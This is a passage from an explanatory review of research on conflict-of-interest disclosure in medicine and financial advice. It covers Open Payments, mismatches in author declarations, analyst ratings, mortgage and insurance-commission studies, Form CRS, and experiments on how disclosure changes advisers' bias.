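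This was a favourable test for disclosure. Patients received the disclosure from the hospital before the visit, so they had time to think and could cancel without explaining why. Unlike the men whose surgeons admitted a bias in person, they did not have to react in front of the doctor.

The letters did inform patients, 57% of whom knew about their physician's ties after their appointments. But patients who received the disclosure trusted their physician and hospital as much as those who did not, and they missed or cancelled no more appointments. Explaining the risks or benefits of the ties made no difference either. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had changed their opinion of their physician.

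One explanation is that patients want to keep trusting their own doctor, especially when they are ill and changing doctors would be difficult. Another is that the letter described a physician's general income from industry without connecting it to a particular prescription or operation, so patients had no specific advice to discount. The researchers measured trust only among patients who came to their appointment and completed the survey, 867 of the 1,276 they asked. The trial is good evidence that letters like these rarely drive patients away, but it doesn't show whether patients became more careful about the treatments their physicians recommended.

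### Open Payments

The hospital's letters covered its own physicians, but the United States also has a national database, Open Payments. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs, devices and medical supplies to report what they give to physicians and teaching hospitals, including small sums, and the government publishes the reports on a searchable website. Because the companies report the payments, the record doesn't depend on doctors' memory or honesty.

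Some supporters expected publicity to make physicians less willing to take money from companies. Joseph Ross of Yale, who co-wrote a study of these payments in the medical journal *JAMA*, told The Hospitalist that they were still common, contrary to that expectation. According to MDedge, the study found that companies paid orthopaedic specialists $1.36 billion and cardiologists $1.29 billion, and that 74.2% of specialists in blood diseases and cancer received something.

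These totals don't prove that Open Payments failed, because companies might have paid even more without it. To measure its effect, researchers need to compare doctors whose payments became public with doctors whose payments did not, but a national law leaves few doctors in the second group. The most useful comparison may be with doctors in states that already required public reporting, since the federal law changed less for them. Any effect might also come from doctors turning down payments to avoid having to disclose them (covered in a later section).

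The database's effect on prescribing is similarly hard to determine. Research shows that physicians who receive meals, payments or attention from a company are significantly more likely to prescribe its products, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. This is a reason to care about the payments, but it does not establish whether physicians prescribe differently once the public can see those payments.

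Some studies find that patients' trust rises when they learn about industry payments, and others find that it falls. Few patients seem to look the payments up. Hwong, Sah and Lehmann reported in 2017 that only 8% of their participants could find their own doctor on a payments website run by the news organisation ProPublica. Most people are more likely to hear about the payments from news stories, which tend to focus on the enormous total and on the minority of doctors who receive very large sums. Such coverage could reduce trust in doctors who take nothing.

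### Missing and inaccurate declarations

Researchers have used Open Payments more successfully to check whether authors tell the truth about their finances. Graham and colleagues collected 21 analyses that compared authors' declarations with another record, and 12 of them used Open Payments. They found enormous variation in how often the two matched completely:

| Authors | Complete agreement |
|---|---|
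| Physicians writing in ophthalmology journals | 1% |
| Authors on skin substitutes for burns | 12% |
| Authors on placental membrane grafts | 15% |
| Authors in oncology | 24% |
| Physicians presenting at trauma surgery meetings | 94% |

The high agreement figures are weak evidence that authors disclose their conflicts. In studies with high agreement, most authors had no industry ties and correctly declared none, while the declarations of those with ties often did not match the records. If 90 of 100 authors have nothing to declare and say so, and the other 10 hide everything, agreement is 90% even though no conflict has been disclosed.

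Large payments did not guarantee disclosure. In a study described by Graham and colleagues, Chimonas and colleagues looked at physicians who had each received at least $1 million from a single maker of orthopaedic devices. Only 15% of them consistently named the company in their later publications.

A mismatch does not always mean an author broke a rule. Most of these analyses assumed that authors should list every commercial tie from a certain period in everything they publish. An author might reasonably consider a lunch with the maker of an unrelated drug irrelevant, but omitting a million dollars from a company in one's own field is harder to explain innocently.

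Some publications have no conflict-of-interest declaration. Graham and colleagues found 28 analyses of how often required statements were present. On average, journal articles included them less often than conference presentations or meta-analyses did. Compliance has not clearly improved since 2009, though many institutions have introduced policies in that time. Of the 81 papers in their review, all about conflict-of-interest policy, nine had no statement about their authors' conflicts. Some authors may have told the editor about conflicts that the journal then did not print.

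Better forms can increase disclosure. When a German medical journal adopted the international standard form, authors reported significantly more conflicts, while there was no comparable rise at journals that kept their old forms. But Lundh and colleagues complain that journals often fail to enforce the rule that authors must disclose a sponsor's role in designing, conducting and publishing a study (reported in TranspariMED, 2017).

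Even an accurate declaration can disappear when researchers pool trials in a systematic review. Each trial report may name its funder, but the review's own declaration covers only the people who wrote it and whoever paid them. Unless the review also lists each trial's funder, someone who reads only the review can't tell whether the drug's maker paid for one trial or all of them. Reviews sometimes leave out their own funding too. *Conflicts of Interest Among Authors of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses* found that six of 23 reviews of melanoma treatments had no funding statement.

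### What researchers have tested

Graham and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2009 and August 2023 on policies about industry funding and conflicts of interest in biomedical research. They screened 6,385 articles and kept 81. Of these, 34 surveyed whether journals or other institutions had policies, 19 checked whether authors complied, and 16 compared declarations with other records. Only 16 examined the policies' effects. Some articles did more than one of these.

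Nearly all the research was about disclosure, with little on alternatives such as banning certain ties or having someone independent manage them. Graham and colleagues also found that researchers rarely separate conflicts by type, size, duration or the sponsor's control over the work, and often combine an author's personal ties and a study's funding into a single yes-or-no variable. Rules that treat a $20,000 payment differently from a $2,000 one may be sensible, but there is little evidence on where to set the threshold.

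They conclude that disclosure is "not particularly effective" at reducing the risk of bias and should not be a primary priority for policy. Their evidence does not fully support the claim about effectiveness. They cite experiments on readers that found little or no effect, but not the one by Kesselheim and colleagues, which found a substantial effect. Those experiments also measured whether readers changed their judgments, and disclosure could reduce bias in other ways, for instance by making authors more careful. Their case for shifting research towards other policies is stronger. After more than a decade of surveys, testing an alternative would be more useful than another count of journals with disclosure rules.

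### Disclosure as data for auditors

Defenders of disclosure can accept most of these findings about readers. John and colleagues, whose trial found no effect, still see several uses for declarations. Editors handle many more manuscripts than any reviewer and may learn which ones need extra scrutiny. Authors who know they must declare a tie may tone down their recommendations. Watchdogs can use declarations to study how conflicts affect research.

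The Cochrane review is the best example of this last use. *Epistemic Corruption* explains that most reports of clinical trials declare their funding, so analysts can sort them by sponsor and compare the results. From thousands of declarations, analysts could learn how much more often sponsored studies favour the product, even if almost everyone who read the original papers had skipped the funding statement. A reader could not have learned this from a single declaration. Declarations therefore help to provide an estimate of the average size of *b*, which individual recipients usually lack.

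Auditors can also examine people whose conflicts readers never see. Peer reviewers' names are usually secret, which makes it difficult for outsiders to manage their conflicts, but *Payments by drug and medical device manufacturers to US peer reviewers* used federal Open Payments data to examine the industry ties of reviewers for major medical journals. Before Open Payments, ProPublica had compiled payments that seven drug companies had made public. *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2012) compared those records with what the highly paid physicians declared in their publications.

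For these purposes, a declaration has to be complete, accurate and in a form that makes comparison easy, but readers don't have to notice it. Omissions distort the comparison because studies with hidden sponsors are counted as independent. In the invented example with drug trials, favourable results were 1.27 times as common in sponsored trials. If one in five of the apparently independent trials had a hidden sponsor who biased the results in the same way, the ratio would fall to about 1.20. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, which examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, addressed this problem by repeating its analysis without the reviews that disclosed no funding source.

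The argument from auditing has limits. Finding that sponsored trials are more favourable on average does not identify which trials are biased, and a patient who took an ineffective drug gains nothing from a meta-analysis published ten years later. The findings also help only if someone acts on them. Editors could demand corrections when declarations don't match payment records, and writers of treatment guidelines could give sponsored trials less weight. Payment records also cover only some researchers. Most studies that checked declarations against Open Payments could examine only physicians, so a statistician or chemist on the same paper could omit a company's payments with much less risk of being noticed.

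## Disclosure in financial advice

Stock exchanges record every trade, so researchers who study financial advice can see what investors do after a conflicted adviser makes a recommendation. This gives them an advantage over researchers who study medicine. They have also found that when advisers have to disclose only some of their interests, business can move to the interests they don't have to disclose. This problem hardly came up in the medical studies.

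### How financial advisers earn their money

Stock analysts at brokerages publish ratings, usually on a scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) gives several reasons these ratings tend to be too high. The brokerage earns a commission when clients trade. Any client can act on a "buy", but a "sell" mostly matters to those who already own the stock, so positive ratings bring in more business. Company managers also complain about low ratings and sometimes stop talking to analysts who give them.

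The pressure is greatest on affiliated analysts, who work for an investment bank that has underwritten the company's shares or bonds (arranged their sale to investors). Companies tend to expect favourable coverage from a bank they have hired, and analysts' pay depends partly on helping the bank win such work. Affiliated analysts can also be too positive in good faith, because a bank usually thinks well of a company before agreeing to finance it, and that view may be too favourable.

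Brokers and insurance agents who work on commission have a simpler conflict. They earn nothing unless the client buys, and they earn more from some products than from others.

A lender may pay a mortgage broker a yield spread premium for arranging a loan with a higher interest rate. In a hypothetical example, a borrower could get a loan at 6% interest with $3,000 in upfront costs, but the broker instead arranges one at 6.5%, and the lender pays him $2,000. If he uses that money to reduce her upfront costs to $1,000, she may be happy with the exchange. If he keeps it, she pays more interest and gets nothing in return.

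### The rules that followed the analyst scandals

After the corporate scandals of 2001 and 2002, US regulators reached the Global Research Analyst Settlement with twelve investment banks. The settlement required barriers between analysts and bankers, funding for independent research, and standardised disclosures, according to *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement*, by the law firm Freshfields. Because these measures were imposed together, any later improvement in ratings would be hard to credit to disclosure alone.

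Some affiliated analysts had become more negative even before the settlement. Over ten years, Malmendier and Shanthikumar counted 154 "sell" or "strong sell" ratings by analysts whose banks had underwritten the company's shares. Of these, 69 came in 2002, the last year, and Morgan Stanley's analysts issued 22 of the 69 while the firm was under investigation. Analysts issued more ratings overall that year, 20,560 compared with an earlier peak of 13,944, but that increase is too small to explain the rise in negative ratings. Scrutiny by regulators and the press probably contributed.

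In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end what remained of the settlement. It said that other rules had largely replaced the settlement's requirements, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers and has its own rule on research analysts, reports that a federal court has approved the change.

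### Large and small investors

*Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) found that large investors allow for analysts' conflicts of interest but small investors don't.

They first measured the bias. Of 121,130 ratings from October 1993 to December 2002, fewer than 5% were "sell" or "strong sell". On a scale where 3 means "hold" and 4 means "buy", unaffiliated analysts averaged 3.76 and affiliated analysts about 4 or higher. The gap was almost the same among companies that had recently issued shares or bonds, so affiliated analysts weren't simply covering a different kind of company.

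Over a year, investors who took the ratings literally would have done 4.5% worse than the market if they followed unaffiliated analysts and 17.8% worse if they followed affiliated ones. Much of that difference probably reflects which companies the analysts covered, because shares often do poorly in the years after a company issues them. Among recent issuers alone, following affiliated analysts returned 11.5%, following unaffiliated analysts returned 13.8%, and buying every stock returned 15.8%.

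The researchers treated trades under $20,000 as coming from individuals and trades over $50,000 as coming from institutions such as pension funds. They then compared how many trades buyers and sellers initiated on the day of each rating and the next trading day, and measured how far the balance departed from normal for that stock. The table shows the reactions to unaffiliated analysts' ratings between February 1994 and July 2001.

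| Rating | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No significant reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No significant reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large investors treated each positive or neutral rating as if it were one step lower. They discounted positive ratings further when the analyst was affiliated, so that even a "strong buy" did not lead them to buy. Small investors reacted the same way to positive ratings from affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. Large investors seem to have had a reasonable estimate of *μ*, the expected bias in the discounting formula, for each kind of analyst, while small investors behaved as if it were zero.

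Large investors may also have reacted less to positive ratings because they already knew the news behind them, but that doesn't explain why they sold after a "hold". Trade size is an imperfect way to identify investors, since an institution can split a big order into small ones. However, the researchers chose their cut-offs using older data that identified the traders, and the results held when they changed the cut-offs.

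The study tested the effect of publicly available information, not of a compulsory warning. The main sample ends before the new rules, and investors had to look up which bank had underwritten a company's shares, though this often took only a few clicks from the stock's page on Yahoo Finance. A bold notice beside the rating might have helped small investors more. Malmendier and Shanthikumar accept that the effort of checking could explain why small investors ignored affiliation, but point out that it can't explain why those investors ignored the general bias, since anyone who followed ratings regularly could have noticed that analysts almost never said "sell". Small investors also showed no preference for analysts at firms that never underwrote anything, whose ratings were the least inflated.

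The same information protected institutions but not individual investors. Institutions employ people who make investment decisions full time, see the results, and lose clients if they keep getting them wrong. An individual who buys shares a few times a year has little chance to learn how far to trust a "buy" recommendation from an affiliated analyst. Large trades later earned 4 to 5 percentage points more per year than small ones, though institutions have other advantages that may explain some of the difference. A regulator who asked only professional investors whether they understood analysts' conflicts would have missed the individuals who were losing money.

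### The mortgage-broker experiment

In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed requiring mortgage brokers to disclose what lenders pay them. But direct lenders would not have to disclose anything similar, even if they charged borrowers the same and earned as much.

Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), two economists at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), tested the idea in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*. They showed more than 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two hypothetical loans, one from a broker and one from a direct lender, on forms that didn't say which was which. They randomly divided the customers into five groups of 103 or 104. Three groups each saw a different version of a disclosure of the yield spread premium on the broker's loan, and the other two saw the costs without a disclosure.

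Everyone compared two pairs of loans. In one pair the broker's loan was cheaper, and in the other the loans cost the same.

| | No disclosure (two groups) | HUD's original version | Revised version | Revised version, FTC wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the broker's loan as cheaper | About 90% | 71% | 72% | 63% |
| Would choose the cheaper loan | 85% and 94% | 65% | 70% | 60% |
| Saw that equal loans cost the same | 95% and 99% | 49% | 53% | 57% |

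Between 16% and 27% of customers who saw a disclosure chose the more expensive loan, compared with at most 3% of those who didn't. When the loans cost the same, most customers who saw a disclosure still chose one instead of saying either would do, and about 75% to 90% of those who chose one picked the direct lender's.

Customers probably counted the premium as an extra cost, although the form already included it in the total they would pay. The effect is related to the disclosure penalty in Sah and Feiler's experiments, where people distrusted an adviser who had given them good advice. But here the disclosure also made people misjudge prices they could see.

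The experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from disclosure, because the researchers never included a pair in which the broker's loan was more expensive. With such a pair, a bias against brokers would have pushed customers towards the better loan. Even then, disclosure would have had little room to help, because about 90% of people could already spot a cheaper loan without it. Real borrowers might do worse, since they have more paperwork and a broker talking them through it.

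Lacko and Pappalardo also used simplified forms, which made customers more likely to notice the disclosure than in practice. If real borrowers reacted as some participants did, they would lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the researchers say this should not be taken as an estimate of the actual cost. FTC staff had also warned publicly in 2002 that the disclosure could confuse borrowers, so the agency had a position to defend. Any resulting bias is unlikely to explain such large differences between randomly assigned groups, and the wording FTC staff wrote did no better than HUD's.

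The researchers recommend making loan costs clearer and encouraging people to compare offers. This seems right whenever people can compare the products themselves. A borrower who knows the total cost of each loan doesn't need to work out how the broker's pay might have influenced the advice.

### Insurance agents in India

In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) studied what happens when advisers must disclose their commission on only one product. They trained people to pose as customers and ask life-insurance agents for a recommendation.

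Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies during a fixed period. Whole life insurance also includes savings. The researchers calculate that in India at the time, term insurance plus a savings account could be worth more than six times as much as whole life insurance. Agents earned far more from whole life because both the premiums and the commission rates were higher.

In early visits, the customers said they wanted cover against risk and would rather save in a bank, but only 9% of agents recommended term insurance. In a later experiment, customers said they needed affordable cover and had heard that term insurance was good. Agents who recommended term insurance proposed about 2.3 million rupees of cover for 31,000 rupees a year, while those who recommended whole life insurance proposed 522,000 rupees of cover for 28,000 rupees a year.

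On 1 July 2010, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commission on unit-linked insurance plans (ULIPs), which resemble whole life policies but invest the savings in shares. Agents already had to disclose the total charges on these plans, so the only new information for customers was how much of those charges went to the agent.

The researchers compared visits made shortly before and after that date by customers who began by asking about ULIPs. Agents recommended a ULIP in 80% to 90% of visits before the rule and in 40% to 65% immediately after it. After adjusting for differences such as the type of insurer and the meeting place, the researchers estimated the drop at 19 percentage points. Recommendations of whole life insurance rose by 17 points, while agents became no more likely to recommend term insurance.

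This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the rule could have caused the drop. The agents visited after the rule were also more likely to represent the state-owned insurer, and the drop among private insurers' agents was not statistically significant on its own. But the timing makes the rule the most likely cause.

Agents apparently expected disclosure to reduce their sales. If so, a disclosure duty can change advice even if no recipient reads a disclosure, because advisers may change what they recommend to avoid making one. That change would have been a success if agents had moved to term insurance.

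Less knowledgeable customers also got worse advice. When customers said they had shopped for insurance before and knew the main types, agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to recommend term insurance, though usually alongside whole life. This result was only marginally significant, but if it is right, the customers least able to discount biased advice also receive more of it.

### Why partial rules move the conflict elsewhere

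Anagol and colleagues think agents weigh the commission on a policy against the chance of selling it. The table applies that idea to invented figures in rupees. Its last four columns give the average commission an agent would earn from recommending each policy. In this example, disclosure cuts the chance of selling a ULIP or a whole life policy by 30%.

| Policy | Commission | Chance of a sale | No disclosure | ULIP disclosed | ULIP and whole life disclosed | Commission capped at 800 |
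|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULIP | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 320 |
| Whole life | 6,000 | 30% | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,260 | 240 |
| Term | 800 | 50% | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Without disclosure, the agent recommends a unit-linked insurance plan (ULIP). When he has to disclose only the ULIP's commission, he switches to whole life. If he must disclose the whole life commission too, he no longer has a reason to switch and goes back to the ULIP. He would prefer term insurance only if disclosure cut his chance of selling either of the other policies by about 80%. A cap on commissions leads him to recommend term insurance without disclosure, because he no longer earns more from the unsuitable policies.

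A disclosure rule that covers every product therefore stops advisers from avoiding disclosure by recommending a different product, but it doesn't necessarily lead to good advice. Anagol and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how much such a rule would help in their Indian study, because the real rule covered only ULIPs.

In the mortgage experiment, the customers shifted instead. Only brokers had to disclose their compensation, so borrowers moved towards direct lenders, who might have been earning just as much. Open Payments has a similar gap, since a company could avoid publicity by hiring a statistician instead of a physician. Any rule that covers only some options gives people a reason to switch to the others, especially when one of those is a close substitute, as whole life insurance was for ULIPs.

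### Commission bans and competition

A commission ban directly reduces the bias in the advice, *b*, while disclosure relies mainly on recipients to increase their discounting, *d*. A ban should therefore protect even a client who never reads the disclosure. When Anagol and colleagues wrote, Britain and Australia had announced bans on commissions to independent financial advisers. India's mutual fund regulator had banned upfront charges, which funds used mainly to pay brokers, in August 2009.

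Bans can also be partial. India's ban covered mutual funds but not insurance, so someone selling investments could still earn a commission on a ULIP, which also invested in shares. The stock-market regulator complained about the unequal treatment, and the insurance regulator responded with the ULIP disclosure rule.

Commissions may also do some good. In a theoretical model by Inderst and Ottaviani, which Anagol and colleagues cite, commissions give advisers a reason to learn which products suit their clients. Commissions may also pay agents to persuade people to buy insurance that they need but would otherwise put off.

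Commissions don't explain all bad advice. The published version of the Indian study, *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), adds a survey of agents and attributes poor advice partly to their limited knowledge of the products, which a ban on commissions wouldn't fix.

None of the three studies compared a ban with disclosure. They support a ban mainly by showing how often disclosure fails to reach or help the people who need it most. The evidence from India also shows that agents kept recommending products with high commissions after disclosure became compulsory for one such product.

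Competition is a less reliable alternative. In India, mentioning another agent had no clear overall effect on the advice, although it made agents about 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance for customers who needed it but thought they wanted whole life. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts' ratings were more inflated for stocks that more analysts covered.

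### Regulation Best Interest and Form CRS

Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has forbidden US brokers to put their own interests ahead of a retail customer's when they make a recommendation. FINRA's *Reg BI and Form CRS* explains that brokers can't satisfy this rule through disclosure alone. Since the same date, brokers have also had to give retail investors Form CRS, a short summary of the firm's services, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history. Investment advisers must provide the form too.

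Before the form became compulsory, the SEC commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to survey 1,816 people about it. Nearly 90% said the form would help them make informed decisions, and 75% said it helped them understand key terms and conflicts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don't understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers*. Interviews, though, showed that participants had not absorbed what they read, so people's opinion of a disclosure is evidently a poor measure of whether they understood it.

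Consumer groups also tested the proposed form. Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, reported that readers noticed some payments gave firms a reason to recommend certain products, but few realised this could make the recommendations they received worse. One investor in Philadelphia first took the section for a list of forbidden conflicts, then read on and concluded that "it sounds like this is what they're allowed to do". The testers had asked people to read the form more carefully than most investors would, so ordinary readers probably understand even less.

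Firms then had to write their own versions. The Institute for the Fiduciary Standard, an advocacy group, examined forms from 29 large firms that act as both brokers and advisers and 12 that charge only fees, and found that identical language blurred the differences in the firms' pay and conflicts, according to InvestmentNews' *Fiduciary advocates call on SEC to fix Form CRS*. An investor can't use the form to choose between a firm that earns commissions and one that charges only fees if both describe their conflicts in the same words.

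These tests measured whether people understood the form, so they provide little evidence of whether the duty to put clients first improved brokers' recommendations. One way to find out would be to send trained customers to brokers, as the researchers did in India. Simply comparing advice before and after June 2020 would be less useful, because the duty and the form took effect together.

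## Conditions under which disclosure improves advice

The clearest improvements in advice come when advisers can avoid disclosure only by giving up the conflict of interest. Giving it up protects their recipients, including those who would never have read the disclosure. The insurance agents in India instead avoided a disclosure rule by recommending a different unsuitable policy. Researchers have also found improvements where professional norms favour the client, where recipients can punish bad advice and, less consistently, where advisers have reputations to protect.

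### Turning down the conflict

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments with an anonymous guessing game. The adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned how many were filled in. The recipient saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate how many of the 900 were filled in, with the help of the adviser's suggestion. The recipient earned $5 for an estimate within 10 dots of the correct number.

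In the first experiment, advisers could not choose how they were paid. They earned $5 if the recipient's estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Disclosure made their advice more biased, as it had with the jars and houses. The average suggestion was 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 without it.

In the second experiment, with 101 pairs, each adviser chose her own pay. She could take $5 if her recipient was accurate, which aligned their interests, or $10 if his estimate was at least 100 dots too high. The share of advisers who accepted the conflict was 63% when they knew recipients would not learn about their pay, and 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average suggestion fell from 62 dots too high to 8, and the share of recipients who came within 10 dots rose from 14% to 35%.

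The third experiment paired 248 alumni of an American university with student recipients and added a group of advisers who could decide whether to disclose.

| | No disclosure | Compulsory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Average suggestion, dots too high | 57 | 23 | 32 |
| Recipients within 10 dots | 30% | 51% | 52% |
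| Recipient's average pay | $1.49 | $2.53 | $2.59 |

Recipients gained because fewer of them had a conflicted adviser, not because they discounted more. Advisers who accepted the conflict exaggerated by 144 dots on average without disclosure and 146 with compulsory disclosure, and their recipients' estimates were 89 and 93 dots too high. So once an adviser had a conflict, compulsory disclosure changed neither *b* nor *d* much. Only 14 advisers accepted a conflict that they had to disclose, so the figures for that group are rough.

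Disclosure also helped recipients believe honest advisers. Advisers who turned down the conflict gave almost exactly the right number in every group. But judging by average pay, only about 42% of their recipients came within 10 dots of the right number when they didn't know the adviser had no conflict, compared with 59% under compulsory disclosure.

The advisers' reasons for refusing are less clear. In the second experiment, those who refused earned $1.79 on average, against $3.33 for those who accepted, and 74% of those who refused gave purely ethical reasons. But people tend to describe their own motives favorably. In the third experiment, advisers who accepted the conflict earned significantly more only when there was no disclosure, so some may have refused because they expected recipients to ignore a conflicted adviser.

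### Why the adviser has to know in advance

Requiring disclosure made advice worse when advisers could not avoid the conflict and better when they could. The pay scales in the first two experiments differed slightly, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the difference in results is easy to explain. Suppose a scientist earned $50,000 from a company last year and learns today that she must disclose it before she reviews the company's product. It is too late to refuse the money, so she can change only her advice, like the advisers in the first experiment. If she had known about the rule when the company first called, she could have turned the money down.

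An expert can still give up some interests after a disclosure rule appears. A scientist who owns shares, for example, can sell them as long as she does so before making her judgment. But she may already have spent years reading the evidence as a shareholder, and selling does not undo that.

Sah and Loewenstein argue that the deterrent effect of disclosure grows with the temptation. Free pens from a drug company are barely tempting and barely embarrassing, while a free holiday is far more tempting and looks far worse. They point to the District of Columbia, where drug companies had to disclose their marketing costs, and where their spending on marketing, including gifts to physicians, fell between 2007 and 2010. They can't tell whether doctors refused gifts or companies stopped offering them, and a decline in one place could have other causes.

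Other field evidence fits the theory less well. Deck and Tracy cite Chen and colleagues, who studied US states that publish payments to physicians and found that payments fell among physicians who accepted less than $100 but rose among those who accepted more. Deck and Tracy also cite Guo and colleagues, who found that the federal Sunshine Act had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay more to fewer doctors. If doctors gave up free lunches but kept consultancies, disclosure removed the conflicts that mattered least. It may still have left more doctors with no conflict.

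Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure in the experiment. All 65 advisers who had refused the conflict disclosed that they had none, and 11 of the 20 who had accepted it disclosed that they had one. Economic theory predicts something like this, because if everyone with nothing to hide discloses, people can infer that the others have something to hide. But the experimenters told recipients whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose, and outside the laboratory people often fail to notice that something hasn't been disclosed. Sah and Loewenstein give the example of films that studios release without showing them to critics first. These earn more than films with bad reviews, because some filmgoers don't work out why there are no reviews.

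*Unintended Effects of Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Stoll, 2020) examined a German database of drug-company payments that listed health professionals only if they consented. The 28,230 entries covered a fraction of the actual payments, and consent fell in the second year. A patient who can't find his doctor in such a database doesn't know whether she took no payments or refused to be listed. The doctor can therefore take payments without disclosing them, which the advisers in the experiment could not do.

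A compulsory rule closes that route but may open others. Cain warns that advisers may avoid meeting the technical conditions that trigger disclosure, even at some loss to themselves. If the disclosure threshold were $5,000, for example, a company could pay an adviser $4,900 and send the rest through the adviser's employer.

### Professional norms

Advisers who can't avoid a conflict may still give better advice after disclosing it, if disclosure reminds them whom they are supposed to serve. Sah tested this in the 2019 studies on professional norms, in which advisers stood to earn real money from biased advice. On her account, disclosure draws advisers' attention to whatever norm they think applies. Disclosing a bonus reminds them of their duty if they believe that clients come first, but it reminds them that self-interest is normal if they believe that people in their position look after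 themselves.

When ordinary participants played the adviser, disclosure tended to increase bias in financial advice and reduce it in medical advice. Among professional financial and medical advisers, whose norms often put clients first, disclosure typically reduced bias.

This could explain much of the disagreement between experiments. The people who advised on jars and houses had no professional standards to uphold and little reason to think they owed the recipient anything. If Sah is right, their behaviour is a poor guide to what a doctor would do, and regulators can't expect this benefit in a field that has no settled norm of putting recipients first, because disclosure only strengthens an existing norm.

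Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, point out a problem with some of the evidence. In some of Sah's experiments, the medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better for the patient, while the financial advisers could plausibly claim to believe their own advice, so the two groups differed in more than their norms. In other versions, Sah removed that excuse from both settings, and medical norms still made a difference. Cain and Banker accept that result but regard it as evidence only about deliberate lying.

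### Sanctions

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, gave recipients a way to punish bad advice. They paired 202 students as advisers and recipients for a single round. Each recipient had 100 points, worth $10, and decided how many to invest in an asset whose value he had to estimate. His investment doubled if his estimate was within 10 of the value and halved otherwise. He knew only that the value was between 1 and 100. The adviser knew that it was between 26 and 50, so unbiased advice would have been 38, the midpoint. If he invested anything, she earned a bonus equal to 40% of his estimate.

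In some sessions the recipient could also decide, before learning the result, to punish bad advice. If he chose to do so and then lost money, he paid 10 points and got nothing back, and the adviser lost 25 points if her suggestion was more than 10 away from the true value of 32.

| | No disclosure, no sanctions | No disclosure, sanctions | Disclosure, no sanctions | Disclosure and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
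| Average distance of suggestion from 38 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Average distance of estimate from true value | 22 | 23 | 22 | 14 |
| Recipient's average earnings, in points | 93 | 102 | 112 | 134 |

Sanctions without disclosure did not reduce the bias. Church and Kuang had expected this, because a recipient who doesn't know about the adviser's incentive has little reason to pay to punish her. With both disclosure and sanctions, suggestions and estimates were significantly better than in the other three groups combined (*p* = .04 for each). How much sanctions added to disclosure is less certain, because the fall in bias from 15 to 10 is small compared with the variation in suggestions within each group, and each group had only 21 to 31 pairs.

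Disclosure alone did not make the advice worse, although it had in the jar experiment. Church and Kuang attribute this to the recipient's freedom not to invest, which would cost the adviser her bonus. The students guessing the value of jars had no such option. When sanctions were unavailable, 22% of recipients who knew about the conflict invested nothing, while every recipient who didn't know invested something.

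Recipients again did little to correct the advice themselves. Their estimates stayed close to the suggestions in all four groups, and only 15% of those who had both the information and the power to punish used that power. Advisers were responding to a threat that few recipients would have carried out. An adviser who pushed an estimate from 38 to 60 earned about 9 extra points, while a 15% chance of losing 25 points is an average loss of less than 4. Advisers who played many rounds might have learned this and gone back to exaggerating.

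The punishment was also unusually accurate. The experimenters knew the true value, so they could fine every adviser whose suggestion was far from it. Church and Kuang acknowledge that outside the laboratory it can be hard to tell whether bad advice was biased or just unlucky, which would weaken the threat.

### Experience, reputation and competition

An adviser in a one-round experiment has no future business to lose. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, had participants play repeatedly. Disclosure at first increased bias, as in the original studies, but the effect shrank or even reversed as advisers gained experience and reputations. An earlier version of the paper, *Disclosing conflict of interest* (Koch and Schmidt, 2006), went further, suggesting that the increase in bias might be an artefact of inexperienced participants and so matter little for professional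 auditors. Both versions also report that disclosure can interfere with reputations, perhaps because recipients who know how an adviser is paid attend less to how good her advice has been.

Deck and Tracy added competition between advisers and got a less favourable result. In each round, advisers looked at photographs of two jars of coins, A and B, and estimated the value of each. Recipients, who never saw the jars, chose between two advisers based on star ratings from earlier rounds, read the chosen adviser's estimates, and picked a jar whose contents they stood to earn. An adviser earned 75 cents for each recipient who chose her and another 50 cents if that recipient picked jar A. Recipients then learned what their own jar was worth, received a figure for the other jar that could be wrong by up to $2, and rated their adviser from one to five stars.

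Without disclosure, advisers valued a jar about the same whether it was A or B. With disclosure, they valued it about 52 cents higher when it was A. They raised their estimates of A and lowered their estimates of B, which made the bias hard to see. In a separate session, people who earned money for accurate guesses still undervalued the jars by $3.17 on average, so a recipient had little chance of spotting a 52-cent bias.

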